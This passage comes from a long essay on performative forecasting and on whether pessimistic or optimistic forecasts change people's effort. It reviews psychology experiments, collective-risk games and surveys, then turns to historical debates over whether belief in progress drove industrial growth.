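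Pessimism can fulfil itself completely if people's behaviour changes sharply when a forecast passes some threshold. Suppose that if townspeople hear a flood risk of up to 50 percent, they all work on the levee and bring the risk down to 10 percent. If they hear anything higher, they all leave and the risk is 90 percent. An engineer who announces 90 percent will be right, but she would have been just as right to announce 10 percent, and the town would probably have survived. She is like someone advising James's climber. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that forecasters can always find predictions that shape outcomes and meet strict tests of accuracy, but that these predictions are not always desirable.

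When a darker forecast instead prompts people to act, a sudden change in their response can mean that no forecast is accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Officials order social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents one. A forecast of 70 percent therefore leads to no outbreak, while a forecast of 30 percent makes one certain because officials don't order distancing. Every possible forecast differs from the chance of an outbreak that results from it.

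Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) argued that in most cases of self-defeating forecasts, at least one correct prediction exists.

A forecaster can solve the Covid problem by predicting what will happen both with and without distancing. "A large outbreak is certain without distancing and will not happen with it" is correct whatever the officials do. This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the officials' decision. If the forecast also frightens families into staying at home without being told to, the forecaster has to include that behaviour in her conditions too.

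Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Suppose each town pays its engineer more for a lower Brier score, which is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. If forecasts had no effect on floods, she would get the lowest average score by stating the true risk.

In the town that responds to warnings by working, the accurate forecast of 31 percent gives her an average score of about 0.213, where lower is better. Announcing 34 percent would improve it slightly to about 0.211, because the higher forecast lowers the actual risk and a rarer flood is easier to predict. In the town that loses heart, she gets her best score by announcing no risk. The actual risk is then 10 percent and her average score is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the accurate forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with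 proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the announcement with the best expected score is almost never one that stays accurate after people react to it.

### What someone would have to measure

To learn whether a dark forecast puts a project on the flat part of the log-odds curve, someone has to estimate the chance of success at several levels of effort. The engineer could give the council estimates for 0, 50 and 100 volunteers. If they are 1, 1.6 and 2.7 percent, the town should consider whether its people could do more good elsewhere. If they are 40, 52 and 64 percent, it should start recruiting. She should also explain how she made these estimates, because if they are based on a rough guess about the river, there may be a large chance that the problem is much easier or harder than they suggest.

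For a shared project, the council needs to know how many contributors it needs, how likely each person thinks the others are to contribute, and whether people would get their money back if too few contribute. It would not learn any of this by asking people whether they are pessimistic in general.

Measuring how long humanity's dangerous period will last is much harder. Useful evidence would show what makes the risk fall, such as whether each new defence removes a danger permanently or only until somebody invents the next weapon. People also have to decide how much they care about distant centuries, which measurement can't settle.

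The slope for a public forecast depends on how the forecast changes what people do and how much their actions change the risk, and these two effects can be studied separately. Suppose that raising the announced risk by 10 points brings out 30 more volunteers, and every 10 volunteers cut the actual risk by 1 point. The actual risk then falls by 3 points, so the slope is −0.3, as in the town that gets to work. If the same announcement drives 50 volunteers away, the risk rises by 5 points and the slope is 0.5. The council could estimate the change in volunteers by describing the same honest figures in brighter or darker terms to randomly chosen streets and counting who turns up. It would need someone who understands levees to estimate how much those volunteers reduce the risk.

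## What experiments and surveys show about hope, fear and effort

When the river town's engineer announces a higher flood risk, the effect on the levee depends partly on whether more or fewer volunteers turn up on Saturday. Psychologists have studied how effort relates to expectations, daydreams, frightening messages and beliefs about the end of the world. But most of their studies measured only what people said they would do. Promising to help with a levee is much easier than carrying sandbags, so it matters whether each study measured actual work.

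### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (2002), the psychologists Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer distinguished expectations, which are judgments of how likely success is, from positive fantasies, which are pleasant daydreams about having succeeded. People often call both optimism. A graduate may think she has a poor chance of finding a job and still enjoy picturing her first day at work.

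Oettingen and Mayer followed graduates looking for work, students with a crush, students facing an exam and patients about to have a hip replaced. They measured each person's expectations and fantasies first, then effort and results weeks, months or in some cases two years later. People who thought success was likely tended to try harder and do better, but those with the most pleasant fantasies tended to try less and do worse, perhaps because they had already enjoyed some of the reward.

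The result for expectations only weakly supports the view that optimism raises effort. These people's expectations were not randomly assigned, and a well-qualified graduate has good reason to expect a job, so her optimism may reflect her prospects without improving them. The result for fantasies is harder to explain this way, since well-qualified people probably have pleasant daydreams too.

Some people seem to work well because they expect to fail. In *Defensive Pessimism*, Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor (1986) studied "defensive pessimists", students who had done well in the past but still expected to do badly on each new task and thought through what might go wrong. In one experiment, the researchers told some students that, given their grades, they should do well on a set of anagrams and puzzles. Defensive pessimists who heard this did worse than those who kept their low expectations. In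 an experiment with darts, Spencer and Norem (1996) found that defensive pessimists threw best after imagining possible mistakes and how they would correct them, while more optimistic students threw best after relaxing.

These tasks took minutes, and the students' past success gave them reason to think preparation would help, so they were pessimistic but not fatalistic. The experiments do show that cheering people up can make them perform worse, which is a reason not to replace every gloomy forecast with a bright one.

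### Pictures of good and bad futures

Fernando and colleagues (2018) tested in *Functions of Utopia* whether imagining an ideal society reduces effort, as pleasant daydreams might. In their first study, people who thought more about ideal societies were more willing to criticise and change their own, but also more likely to use the ideal one as an escape. In a second study, asking some participants to imagine an ideal society raised their intention to criticise and change the real one. A third study suggested that the benefit came from imagining the ideal society first and then comparing the present with it. The comparison may distinguish a useful vision from a daydream by showing people what is missing.

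This gives some support to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's existential hope, though only for intentions. In a larger experiment, imagining a bad future motivated people more than imagining a good one. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group that did none. One group imagined living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented, and another imagined living in a good future that such action had produced. Two more groups imagined a fictional character in these futures. For each of 12 actions, such as driving less or donating, everyone then marked on a seven-point scale whether they intended to do more or less of it.

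Imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions to act more than any other exercise, and also made people angrier and more afraid. Neither version of the good future reliably raised intentions. However, the bad future was preventable, so participants pictured what would happen if people failed to act. The experiment can't show what they would have done after picturing a disaster nobody could stop.

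The study also has other limits. The participants were paid online volunteers who already believed in climate change, and a larger share of them were liberal than in the country as a whole. They could click through to real petitions and sign them, which would have been a modest test of action, but a programming error lost some of the records of who did.

### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing the harm they may suffer if they ignore its advice. Public health agencies use fear appeals about smoking, cancer and other diseases, and campaigners use them about the climate. *Can you picture it* (2025) describes a dispute among researchers who study climate messages. Some worry that warnings alone make people feel helpless, while others worry that leaving out the threat makes them complacent.

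The most common way to reconcile these views is to say that fear motivates people who think they can do something about the threat. Psychologists call this belief perceived efficacy and divide it into two parts. Self-efficacy is the belief that you can follow the advice, and response efficacy is the belief that the advice will work. Someone who is sure she can fill sandbags but also sure the levee will fail has self-efficacy without response efficacy.

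*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to threats. In this theory, people who see a serious threat and believe they can deal with it try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Those who doubt they can deal with it try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or telling themselves that the threat is small. In the river town, a more frightening forecast would then bring out the residents who trust the levee, while the fatalists would stay home.

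In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this and several other theories with a meta-analysis that pooled results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a fear appeal with those of a comparison group. On average, fear appeals moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. This means that the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than roughly 61 percent of the comparison group.

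Fear appeals had a stronger effect when they told people that they could follow the advice or that it would work. Fear appeals without such a statement did not backfire, and the researchers found no circumstances in which any did. They also rejected an old theory that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones. That result lends some support to Günther Anders, who wanted people to feel as much fear as the nuclear danger warranted.

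The meta-analysis therefore supports a weak version of the efficacy theory. Reassurance about the remedy makes fear more useful, but fear does not usually harm people who get no reassurance. This still does not test fatalism, because leaving out a statement that a remedy works is different from convincing people that it doesn't. A woman who reads an alarming leaflet about breast cancer probably already knows that doctors can treat it when they find it early. Readers of a bleak forecast about civilisation may have no such prior belief that a remedy works.

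Only 9 percent of the articles were unpublished, so the average may also be too high if researchers tended not to publish disappointing results. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether the messages frightened anybody, and some messages may have worked simply by informing people. Fear appeals also did better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended an ongoing one. Fear may therefore do more to get people to vote for the levee budget than to keep them building the levee over many Saturdays.

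The meta-analysis did not end the argument over fear appeals. It cited an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) that had found negative effects for some outcomes. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents who still think that such messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

A Berkeley study of climate messages found one such defensive reaction. Frightening messages could make people who strongly believed that the world is fair and stable less willing to reduce their carbon footprint, the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, explained that such people protect their view of the world by discounting the evidence. They were less willing to act because they decided the problem was minor, not because they thought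 it was hopeless.

Sinclair and colleagues' results also complicate the efficacy theory. A quiz about how much various actions reduce emissions strengthened people's belief that those actions would help, but not their intention to take them. The scenario of a preventable bad future increased intentions without changing people's beliefs about how much the actions would help. People may need some confidence in the remedy before fear can move them, and above a certain level, more confidence may add little. Nobody has established what that level is.

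### Good news and complacency

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, asked whether news of such progress would encourage people. Some commentators had argued that the public was tired of gloom and that hope would motivate people more.

In their main experiment, Hornsey and Fielding gave each of 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made people feel less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help. It also didn't make people feel that their efforts could succeed, although advocates of such messages had predicted it would.

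This is direct but limited evidence for complacency. The experiment compared good news with bad news, so it does not show that good news made people less motivated than no news would have. It also measured motivation after people had read one short text. And the good news was about what others had already achieved, which told readers little about what they could do themselves. Hearing that the levee is nearly finished might well keep the river town's volunteers at home, but hearing that 50 more volunteers would finish it is also good news and gives them a reason to come.

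Given this, Routledge's hope that lessons about past progress would make Americans more active looks doubtful. Such lessons may make people more hopeful about the future without making them work harder on a particular problem.

A survey described in Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) helps to show which kinds of hope and doubt go with action. The researchers distinguished "constructive" hope, such as the belief that humanity will rise to the occasion, from false hope, such as the belief that nature will take care of the climate. They also distinguished doubt that others will act, such as the belief that most people are unwilling to, from doubt that humans can affect the climate at all, because "you can't fight Mother Nature".

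People with constructive hope were more willing to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, and so were people who doubted that others would act. People with false hope and people who thought human action made no difference were less willing. The survey can't show whether the attitudes or the unwillingness came first, since fatalism may also be an excuse for doing nothing.

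### Sharing a post and planting a tree

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) measured what people did as well as what they said. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. In one deliberately gloomy exercise, they told people, with pictures, that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

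Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do a dull task to have real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and they had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

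The gloomy message increased willingness to share the fact by 12.1 percent, more than any other exercise. But people who read the message planted fewer trees than the control group. None of the 11 exercises increased tree planting in the main analysis.

The researchers list helplessness among the possible explanations for the gloomy message's effect, but other results make it less likely to be the whole explanation. Writing a letter to a child about one's efforts to protect the planet also reduced tree planting, and so did a friendly appeal to work together. Like the gloomy message, both exercises took a long time. Participants had signed up for a survey of about 15 minutes, so those who had spent more of it on an exercise may have had less patience left for searching through numbers. When the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took, some of the negative effects remained, but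 five other exercises now appeared to increase tree planting. The researchers had not planned this adjustment in advance, so the adjusted results are only suggestive.

The task also limited participants to eight pages, and so to eight trees. About half reached that limit, so no message could have increased the number of trees they planted.

Low response efficacy, or doubt that an action will help, doesn't easily explain the gap between sharing and planting. The researchers told everyone that cutting meat and dairy was an easy way to fight climate change, and that planting trees was one of the best ways to fight it. The bigger difference was that sharing takes a moment, while planting took several minutes of tedious work. Participants could also count as willing to share without sharing anything.

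The letter to a child shows the same gap more clearly. It raised support for climate policies more than any other exercise, by 2.6 percent, but reduced the number of trees people planted. In Sinclair and colleagues' experiment, a very similar letter was also among the most effective ways to raise people's intention to act. Measuring only policy support or intentions would have made the letter look like a good way to get people to put in effort.

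Still, people who said they supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees, and this held within each of the 12 groups. A town could therefore reasonably look for volunteers among residents who say they support the levee. But a leaflet that raises that support by a few points won't necessarily bring out more volunteers.

The gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among participants with low to moderate belief in climate change, which fits the Berkeley finding about people who discount frightening evidence. Yet it increased willingness to share even among many sceptics.

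Academics in a linked study did badly at predicting these effects on American participants. They predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of both Romer's confidence that pessimism produces apathy and Jonas's confidence that fear produces caution.

### When the whole group has to pay

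The tree-planters worked alone, but many disasters can be prevented only if enough people contribute. Milinski and colleagues (2008) turned this problem into a game with real money. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six players each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

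The fair share was €20 each. The table compares what a player could expect to keep if everyone paid that share with what she could expect if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

Players who kept their money in the 10 percent version were not complacent, because they would on average end up richer by letting the group fail. The group clearly gained from reaching the target only in the 90 percent version.

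As with Kelly's two towns, a greater danger reduces how much each player needs to trust the others. Suppose a player cares only about the money she expects to keep, and the other five will either pay their full shares or leave the group short whatever she does. If she doesn't pay her €20, nobody will make it up. At a 90 percent risk, paying makes sense if she thinks the others are more than about 11 percent likely to pay. At 50 percent, she would have to be certain that they will pay just to break even.

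*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people contributed more when the risk was high. Yet even at a 90 percent risk, only about half of the groups reached the target. Groups that failed often did so by a small margin, so their players had paid nearly enough to be safe and still faced the loss.

The game is good evidence about effort because players gave up real money and the researchers set the danger themselves. Players contributed more when the forecast was darker, as you would expect of people who value their savings and can see how to protect them. But half of the groups still failed even when everyone believed a dark and accurate forecast, because fear did not solve the problem of trust between players.

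Talking about the future may help with that. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later game of this type in which players could tell each other how they felt and how they thought things would go. Groups that could do this had better results. Selfish players ignored the messages, but cooperative ones kept investing for longer after the group had fallen behind, when they might otherwise have given up. These results fit well with Kelly's argument that cooperation requires a kind of optimism about other people. However, the groups were helped by signals from other players, which a cheerful view of the century would not have provided.

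A game that ends after ten rounds is a poor model of a danger that lasts for decades. The players also knew the exact risk and the exact sum that would remove it, but people facing an existential risk know neither.

### People who expect the end of the world

If pessimistic beliefs made people give up, those who expect the world to end soon should be the least interested in preventing disasters. Billet, White and colleagues tested this in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026) by surveying 1,409 American adults, after six pilot studies with 2,079 people. Nearly one in three adults in the main survey believed the world would end within their lifetime.

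*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a questionnaire that asked people separately how soon the world would end, whether humans would cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force would, how much influence they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each person then read about one of five kinds of global danger: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was, how much harm from it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

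People who thought the end was near saw the dangers as more severe and supported more extreme action. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the dangers more seriously, but those who expected a divine power to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained when the researchers accounted for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

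The result for divine causes may reflect fatalism, since a person who thinks God has set the date of the end has little reason to expect a law to change it. The result for people who expect the end soon is harder to reconcile with the claim that pessimism reduces effort. But the survey was correlational, and anxious people may see both the end of the world and every particular danger as closer and worse. It also recorded support for measures that required nothing of the respondent. Support for martial law isn't the same as useful effort, since martial law might do more harm than good.

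One finding casts some doubt on the measure. People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, yet they also supported more extreme action to prevent it. The researchers found this puzzling. Perhaps some respondents like drastic action for its own sake, in which case their support is a poor measure of how much they want to prevent a catastrophe.

In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His survey did not test this, and the answers of people who thought the end was near, if anything, suggest the opposite.

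Unlike Billet's survey, one by Avery Goods, a doctoral candidate in political science, found signs of discouragement. She questioned 2,053 Americans in April 2024 about what she calls an "apocalyptic mindset" and reported the results on the CPS Blog. The third of respondents with the most apocalyptic outlook were about 10 percent less motivated to vote than the rest. People with this outlook also reported taking part less in other political activities, such as attending rallies or donating to campaigns. Goods warns that they risk creating a self-fulfilling prophecy.

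The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because Goods defines an apocalyptic mindset as the belief that America's future is both bleak and uncontrollable. She asked respondents how bleak the future would be and whether Americans could overcome their problems. Her scale therefore combines a bleak forecast with something close to fatalism, and either could explain the weaker motivation to vote. Voting is also a poor measure of concern among people who think no candidate would help. Her survey, like Billet's, was correlational, and she did not know who had actually voted.

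Randle's *Many fear the worst for humanity* reports on a 2015 survey of more than 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It found that 54 percent put the risk of their way of life ending within a century at 50 percent or more, and 24 percent gave the same odds for human extinction. Asked how to respond, 78 percent agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future, and 48 percent agreed that the future looks so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". Some people must therefore have agreed with both statements.

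These shares add up to 126 percent, so at least 26 percent of respondents agreed with both statements. They may have meant that society should change while they looked after their own families, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable. Either way, a town council couldn't use their answers to predict whether they would show up at the levee.

Research on messages about AI has so far measured worry more than effort. Billet's survey included unregulated artificial intelligence among its technological dangers, but he did not test any messages about it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, who were shown headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe, but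 no less concerned about present harms such as bias. This answers critics who say that talk of extinction crowds out other worries. The experiments do not show whether people who read the headlines went on to do more or less about AI.

### From fear to work

Health researchers have surprisingly little evidence on what frightened people actually do, even though clinics keep records of who turns up. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people had the injection.

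One null result doesn't prove that fear never changes behaviour, and the players in Milinski's game did pay more when the danger was greater. But where researchers have compared what people say with what they do, frightening messages have usually had more effect on what people say. A council can't count on a message that raises support by 12 percent to bring in 12 percent more volunteers, and it may bring in no extra volunteers at all.

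Fear seems most likely to move people to act when they accept that the danger is real and know of something they can do quickly that would reduce it. It also helps if they see some sign that others will do their part. The evidence that fear paralyses people is weaker than many critics of doomsayers assume. It is strongest for people who think nothing can be done, but even there it comes mostly from surveys that can't separate cause from effect. Sceptics are more likely to respond to a frightening message with disbelief.

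For the second link in the chain, the claim that pessimism lowers effort, this means that a pessimistic forecast alone is a poor predictor of who will give up. An engineer who warns of an 80 percent risk of flooding will probably do less harm if she also explains how far a levee would reduce that risk, though the explanation may not persuade anyone to help build the levee.

Nearly all of these studies involved members of the public who spent a few minutes on a message or a game. No experiment described here followed someone who works on a danger for ten years and slowly comes to think it hopeless. If such a person is also hard to replace, her despair would matter more than that of a thousand survey respondents.

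## Whether belief in progress has produced progress

Psychologists can observe how people behave minutes after reading a gloomy message, but Kelly's claim that optimists decide the future and Deutsch's warning against holding back knowledge out of fear concern whole societies over centuries, so most of the evidence has to come from history. The usual test case is Britain's Industrial Revolution, which began around 1760 and started the long rise in living standards that people often mean by progress. If Britons believed in progress before they had seen much of it, their belief may have helped produce it. If they believed in it because they had seen steam engines and railways, then the gloom in rich countries today may be a result of slow growth, and cheering people up won't bring growth back.

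### Mokyr's culture of growth

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known case that belief in progress came before progress itself. The Roots of Progress' *The virtuousness of technology* quotes him calling belief in progress a "critical cultural belief that drives economic growth".

Mokyr (2013), in *Progress, Useful Knowledge and the Origins of the Industrial Revolution*, explains that people had to think material progress was possible and desirable but would not happen on its own, so somebody needed a programme to bring it about. Much of the programme came from Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who urged scholars in the early seventeenth century to stop relying on Aristotle, do experiments and use the results to make life easier. Like Romer's child planning her treehouse, Mokyr's believers thought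 a bright future depended on what they did.

Before scholars could believe in progress, they had to stop assuming that the ancient Greeks and Romans knew best. In 1668 the clergyman Joseph Glanvill published a book listing, science by science, what people had discovered since Aristotle. Henry Stubbe, a physician, dismissed hopes of such progress because he thought human nature was incapable of it, which is a kind of fatalism about science. Glanvill's side won, partly because it could show that knowledge accumulates. Scholars now had microscopes and telescopes, which Galen and Ptolemy had lacked.

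Mokyr thinks they won in Europe because nobody there had the power to silence them. Kings and churches persecuted heretics but were too divided to do it together, and a scholar in trouble could often find a protector across the border. The Czech thinker Jan Amos Comenius moved between Moravia, Poland, Sweden, Hungary, London and Amsterdam. Scholars in these places read one another's books and exchanged letters in a network known as the Republic of Letters, so someone with a good idea could become famous across the continent.

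This explanation makes it harder to say what belief itself contributed, because free debate may have produced both the optimism and the inventions. Scholars who can argue freely and build on one another's work will probably discover more, even if they are gloomy about the future. Isaac Newton spent years trying to work out from the Bible when the present age would end.

Mokyr also accepts part of the charge that he has cause and effect the wrong way round. In *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought* (2017), he writes that Europeans understandably came to believe in progress because they had experienced a great deal of it between 1450 and 1550. They had learned to print books, sailed to every region of the world and improved their guns, mines and metalworking. But he argues that experience was not enough by itself, since Song China and the medieval Islamic world also had centuries of scientific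 and technical advances, and what happened in Europe did not happen there.

The reply shows that early successes do not automatically continue. It does not show that China or the Islamic world lacked only the right belief, because they differed from Europe in many other ways, and there are too few such cases to separate the effects of these differences. Similarly, the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth argues in *Culture and the Great Escape* that because only one country can industrialise first, and only once, statistics can do little to decide between rival explanations of why it was Britain.

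Mokyr's conclusions are milder than the line about a belief that "drives" growth. In 2013 he wrote that belief in progress was "probably neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for progress, though an important element. In 2017 he suggested that it may have helped to overcome resistance to growth. That is plausible, since guilds or clergy who think an invention is harmful or impious can stop it, however hard the inventor works. If so, optimism may have helped mainly by making other people less likely to obstruct inventors, whereas the usual claim about pessimism is that it makes inventors themselves give up.

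There may also have been few optimists. The economist Enrico Spolaore, reviewing Mokyr's book, describes beliefs changing gradually through an intellectual elite. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that ordinary people did not see technological progress as a major force until about the 1860s, when trains, electric lights and mass production began to change daily life in the cities. Britain had been industrialising for a century by then, so a hopeful public can hardly have started industrialisation.

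Voth doubts that the scholars' ideas did much for manufacturers either. Historians have often cited the Lunar Society of Birmingham, where industrialists met men of science, as evidence that they did. Voth reports that most local businessmen seem to have enjoyed science as entertainment, and that James Watt and Matthew Boulton appear more unusual the more closely historians look at the archives.

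### Counting the language of progress

Because famous writers like Bacon and Glanvill may not have been typical, Mokyr also checked how often words such as "progress" and "improvement" appear in Google's collection of digitised books. The words became more common around the time of the English Civil War, then rose more slowly until the second third of the eighteenth century, when the rise picked up again. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that this caused the inventions after 1760, but he found the timing suggestive.

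Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, made a much more careful count, using 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They described their method in a January 2024 draft. Software grouped words that tend to occur in the same volumes into 60 topics, which the researchers used to measure how far each volume was about science, religion or political economy. They also gave each volume a progress score, based on words from dictionaries and thesauruses, and an industrial score, based on words from the indexes of a late-Victorian handbook of machinery.

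Works that combined science with political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. Works that used a lot of industrial language did too, starting in the eighteenth century. In the draft, works of pure science were largely neutral. This fits Mokyr's account rather well, since he would expect the hopeful books to be those for people who wanted to put knowledge to use.

However, the dates changed between drafts. In the January 2024 draft, which used 173,031 works, Almelhem and colleagues dated the separation between the languages of science and religion to the seventeenth century. They changed this to the late seventeenth century in a May 2024 draft and to the mid-eighteenth in the published version. They also dated the progress-oriented language of industrial works to the seventeenth century in the January abstract, but to the eighteenth in the published one. Revisions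 are normal, and the final sample is larger, but the argument is about which came first, and a shift of a century can reverse the order.

*When Did Growth Begin?* estimates that English productivity began growing in 1600, at about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The earlier rate would have raised productivity by nearly half over two centuries. If these estimates and the published dates for the language of progress are both right, productivity had been growing for at least a century before that language appeared in English industrial books. Belief in progress could still help explain why growth sped up later.

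Even if the words had clearly come first, they might not have caused anything. People who wrote about machines may have been describing improvements they had already seen in workshops, before the effects were large enough to show up in national figures. The words also changed meaning. Landowners who wrote about "improvement" in 1650 often meant the profit from their fields. The possibility that libraries kept the forward-looking books and threw out the rest is a less serious problem than it looks. The researchers point out that this would make the early centuries look more progressive than they were, which would hide a later rise.

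A count of English books also can't explain why England industrialised before its neighbours. Comparing places gives better evidence, and Voth describes a study by Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) that does this. They found that French towns with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the Enlightenment, adopted new technology faster by the 1840s. The subscriptions came decades before the machines, so the machines probably didn't cause them. But people who could afford and understand an encyclopaedia were also likely to have money, education and useful connections. The subscriptions show where educated readers lived, but they are only indirect evidence of what those readers expected of the future.

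Other explanations don't require optimism. The economic historian Robert Allen argued that British employers adopted machines because wages were high and coal was cheap. Voth and his colleagues found some support for this in the Napoleonic Wars, when threshing machines spread faster in places where military recruitment had left farms short of men. Farmers there had a good reason to buy machines whether or not they believed in progress. The machines also spread faster where more apprentices had trained in mechanical trades, so skills seem to have mattered too.

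*Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch (2024) applied the same kind of word count to the present. He reported that words about progress, improvement and the future had become about 25 percent less frequent in the West since the 1960s, while words about threats, risks and worries had become several times more common. Economic growth had slowed over the same period. He thought the turn towards caution could be a "catastrophic mistake" and wrote that advocates of growth "must defeat the doomers".

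His figures show a real change in what people print, but part of it may come from the kinds of books Google collected. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) found that scientific writing takes up a growing share of that collection. A medical article about the "risk factors" for heart disease adds to the count of worried words, even though the research may be helping to cure the disease. Economic growth and writing about progress also declined over the same sixty years, but this doesn't show which declined first. Growth in the West slowed sharply after the oil shock of 1973, and people who lived through the following decade's shortages and unemployment had good reasons to write less about progress.

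Fear of the future has also coincided with growth. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* dates the first widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years just after the First World War, so that fear was clearly a response to events. Western economies grew fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, while Günther Anders and many others were warning of nuclear annihilation.

### Stories, newspapers and speeches

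The psychologist David McClelland tried to measure a country's motivation from what it gave its children to read. For *The Achieving Society* (1961), he collected stories from school reading books, covering more than twenty countries around 1925 and about forty around 1950. Coders who did not know his predictions looked for signs of the "need for achievement", the wish to do something difficult and do it well. Countries whose stories showed more of this need went on to increase their electricity output faster than he would otherwise have expected.

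Finison (1976), Mazur and Rosa (1977) and Gilleard (1989) compared his scores with growth in later years and found that the scores did not predict it. A correlation that disappears in the next period may well have been a coincidence, especially with so few countries and so many possible measures of growth. Even if the original result was sound, the stories may not have caused the growth that followed. A government that had already decided to industrialise might have ordered schoolbooks about hard-working children as part of the plan.

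McClelland's need for achievement is also a stance, whereas belief in progress includes a forecast. A boy in a story who works all night to build a boat may have no opinion about whether his country is improving, or even whether the boat will float.

Researchers who used a similar method to look for cheerful expectations got nearly the opposite of what admirers of optimism would predict. Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses*, analysed 99 articles about the financial crisis from *USA Today*, one for each week between August 2007 and June 2009. A computer counted four kinds of words in each article, and the researchers combined the standardised counts as follows:

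(positive emotion − negative emotion) + (future tense − past tense)

The higher an article scored, the more the Dow Jones share index tended to fall in the following week. The correlation was −0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in the index's weekly changes. The relationship was weaker a month later and no longer statistically significant.

The researchers then scored all 21 inaugural addresses by American presidents from 1933 to 2009. More positive speeches preceded worse changes in output and unemployment over the next four years. The correlation was −0.55, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation. In both studies, earlier economic changes did not predict how positive the articles or speeches were.

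One of the researchers was Gabriele Oettingen, who had earlier found that job seekers with pleasant daydreams sent out fewer applications. She and her colleagues suggest that a whole society can make the same mistake by enjoying an imagined boom instead of preparing for trouble. They acknowledge that their correlations cannot show this.

Reduced effort is an unlikely explanation for the newspaper result, since a country's effort cannot drop far enough in one week to move the stock market. A better guess is that executives and officials offer reassurance when they know trouble is coming. In February 2009, *USA Today* described the head of General Motors as having an unshakable belief that things would get better soon. His company, which had lost billions of dollars, filed for bankruptcy less than four months later, and his confidence almost certainly did not cause the bankruptcy.

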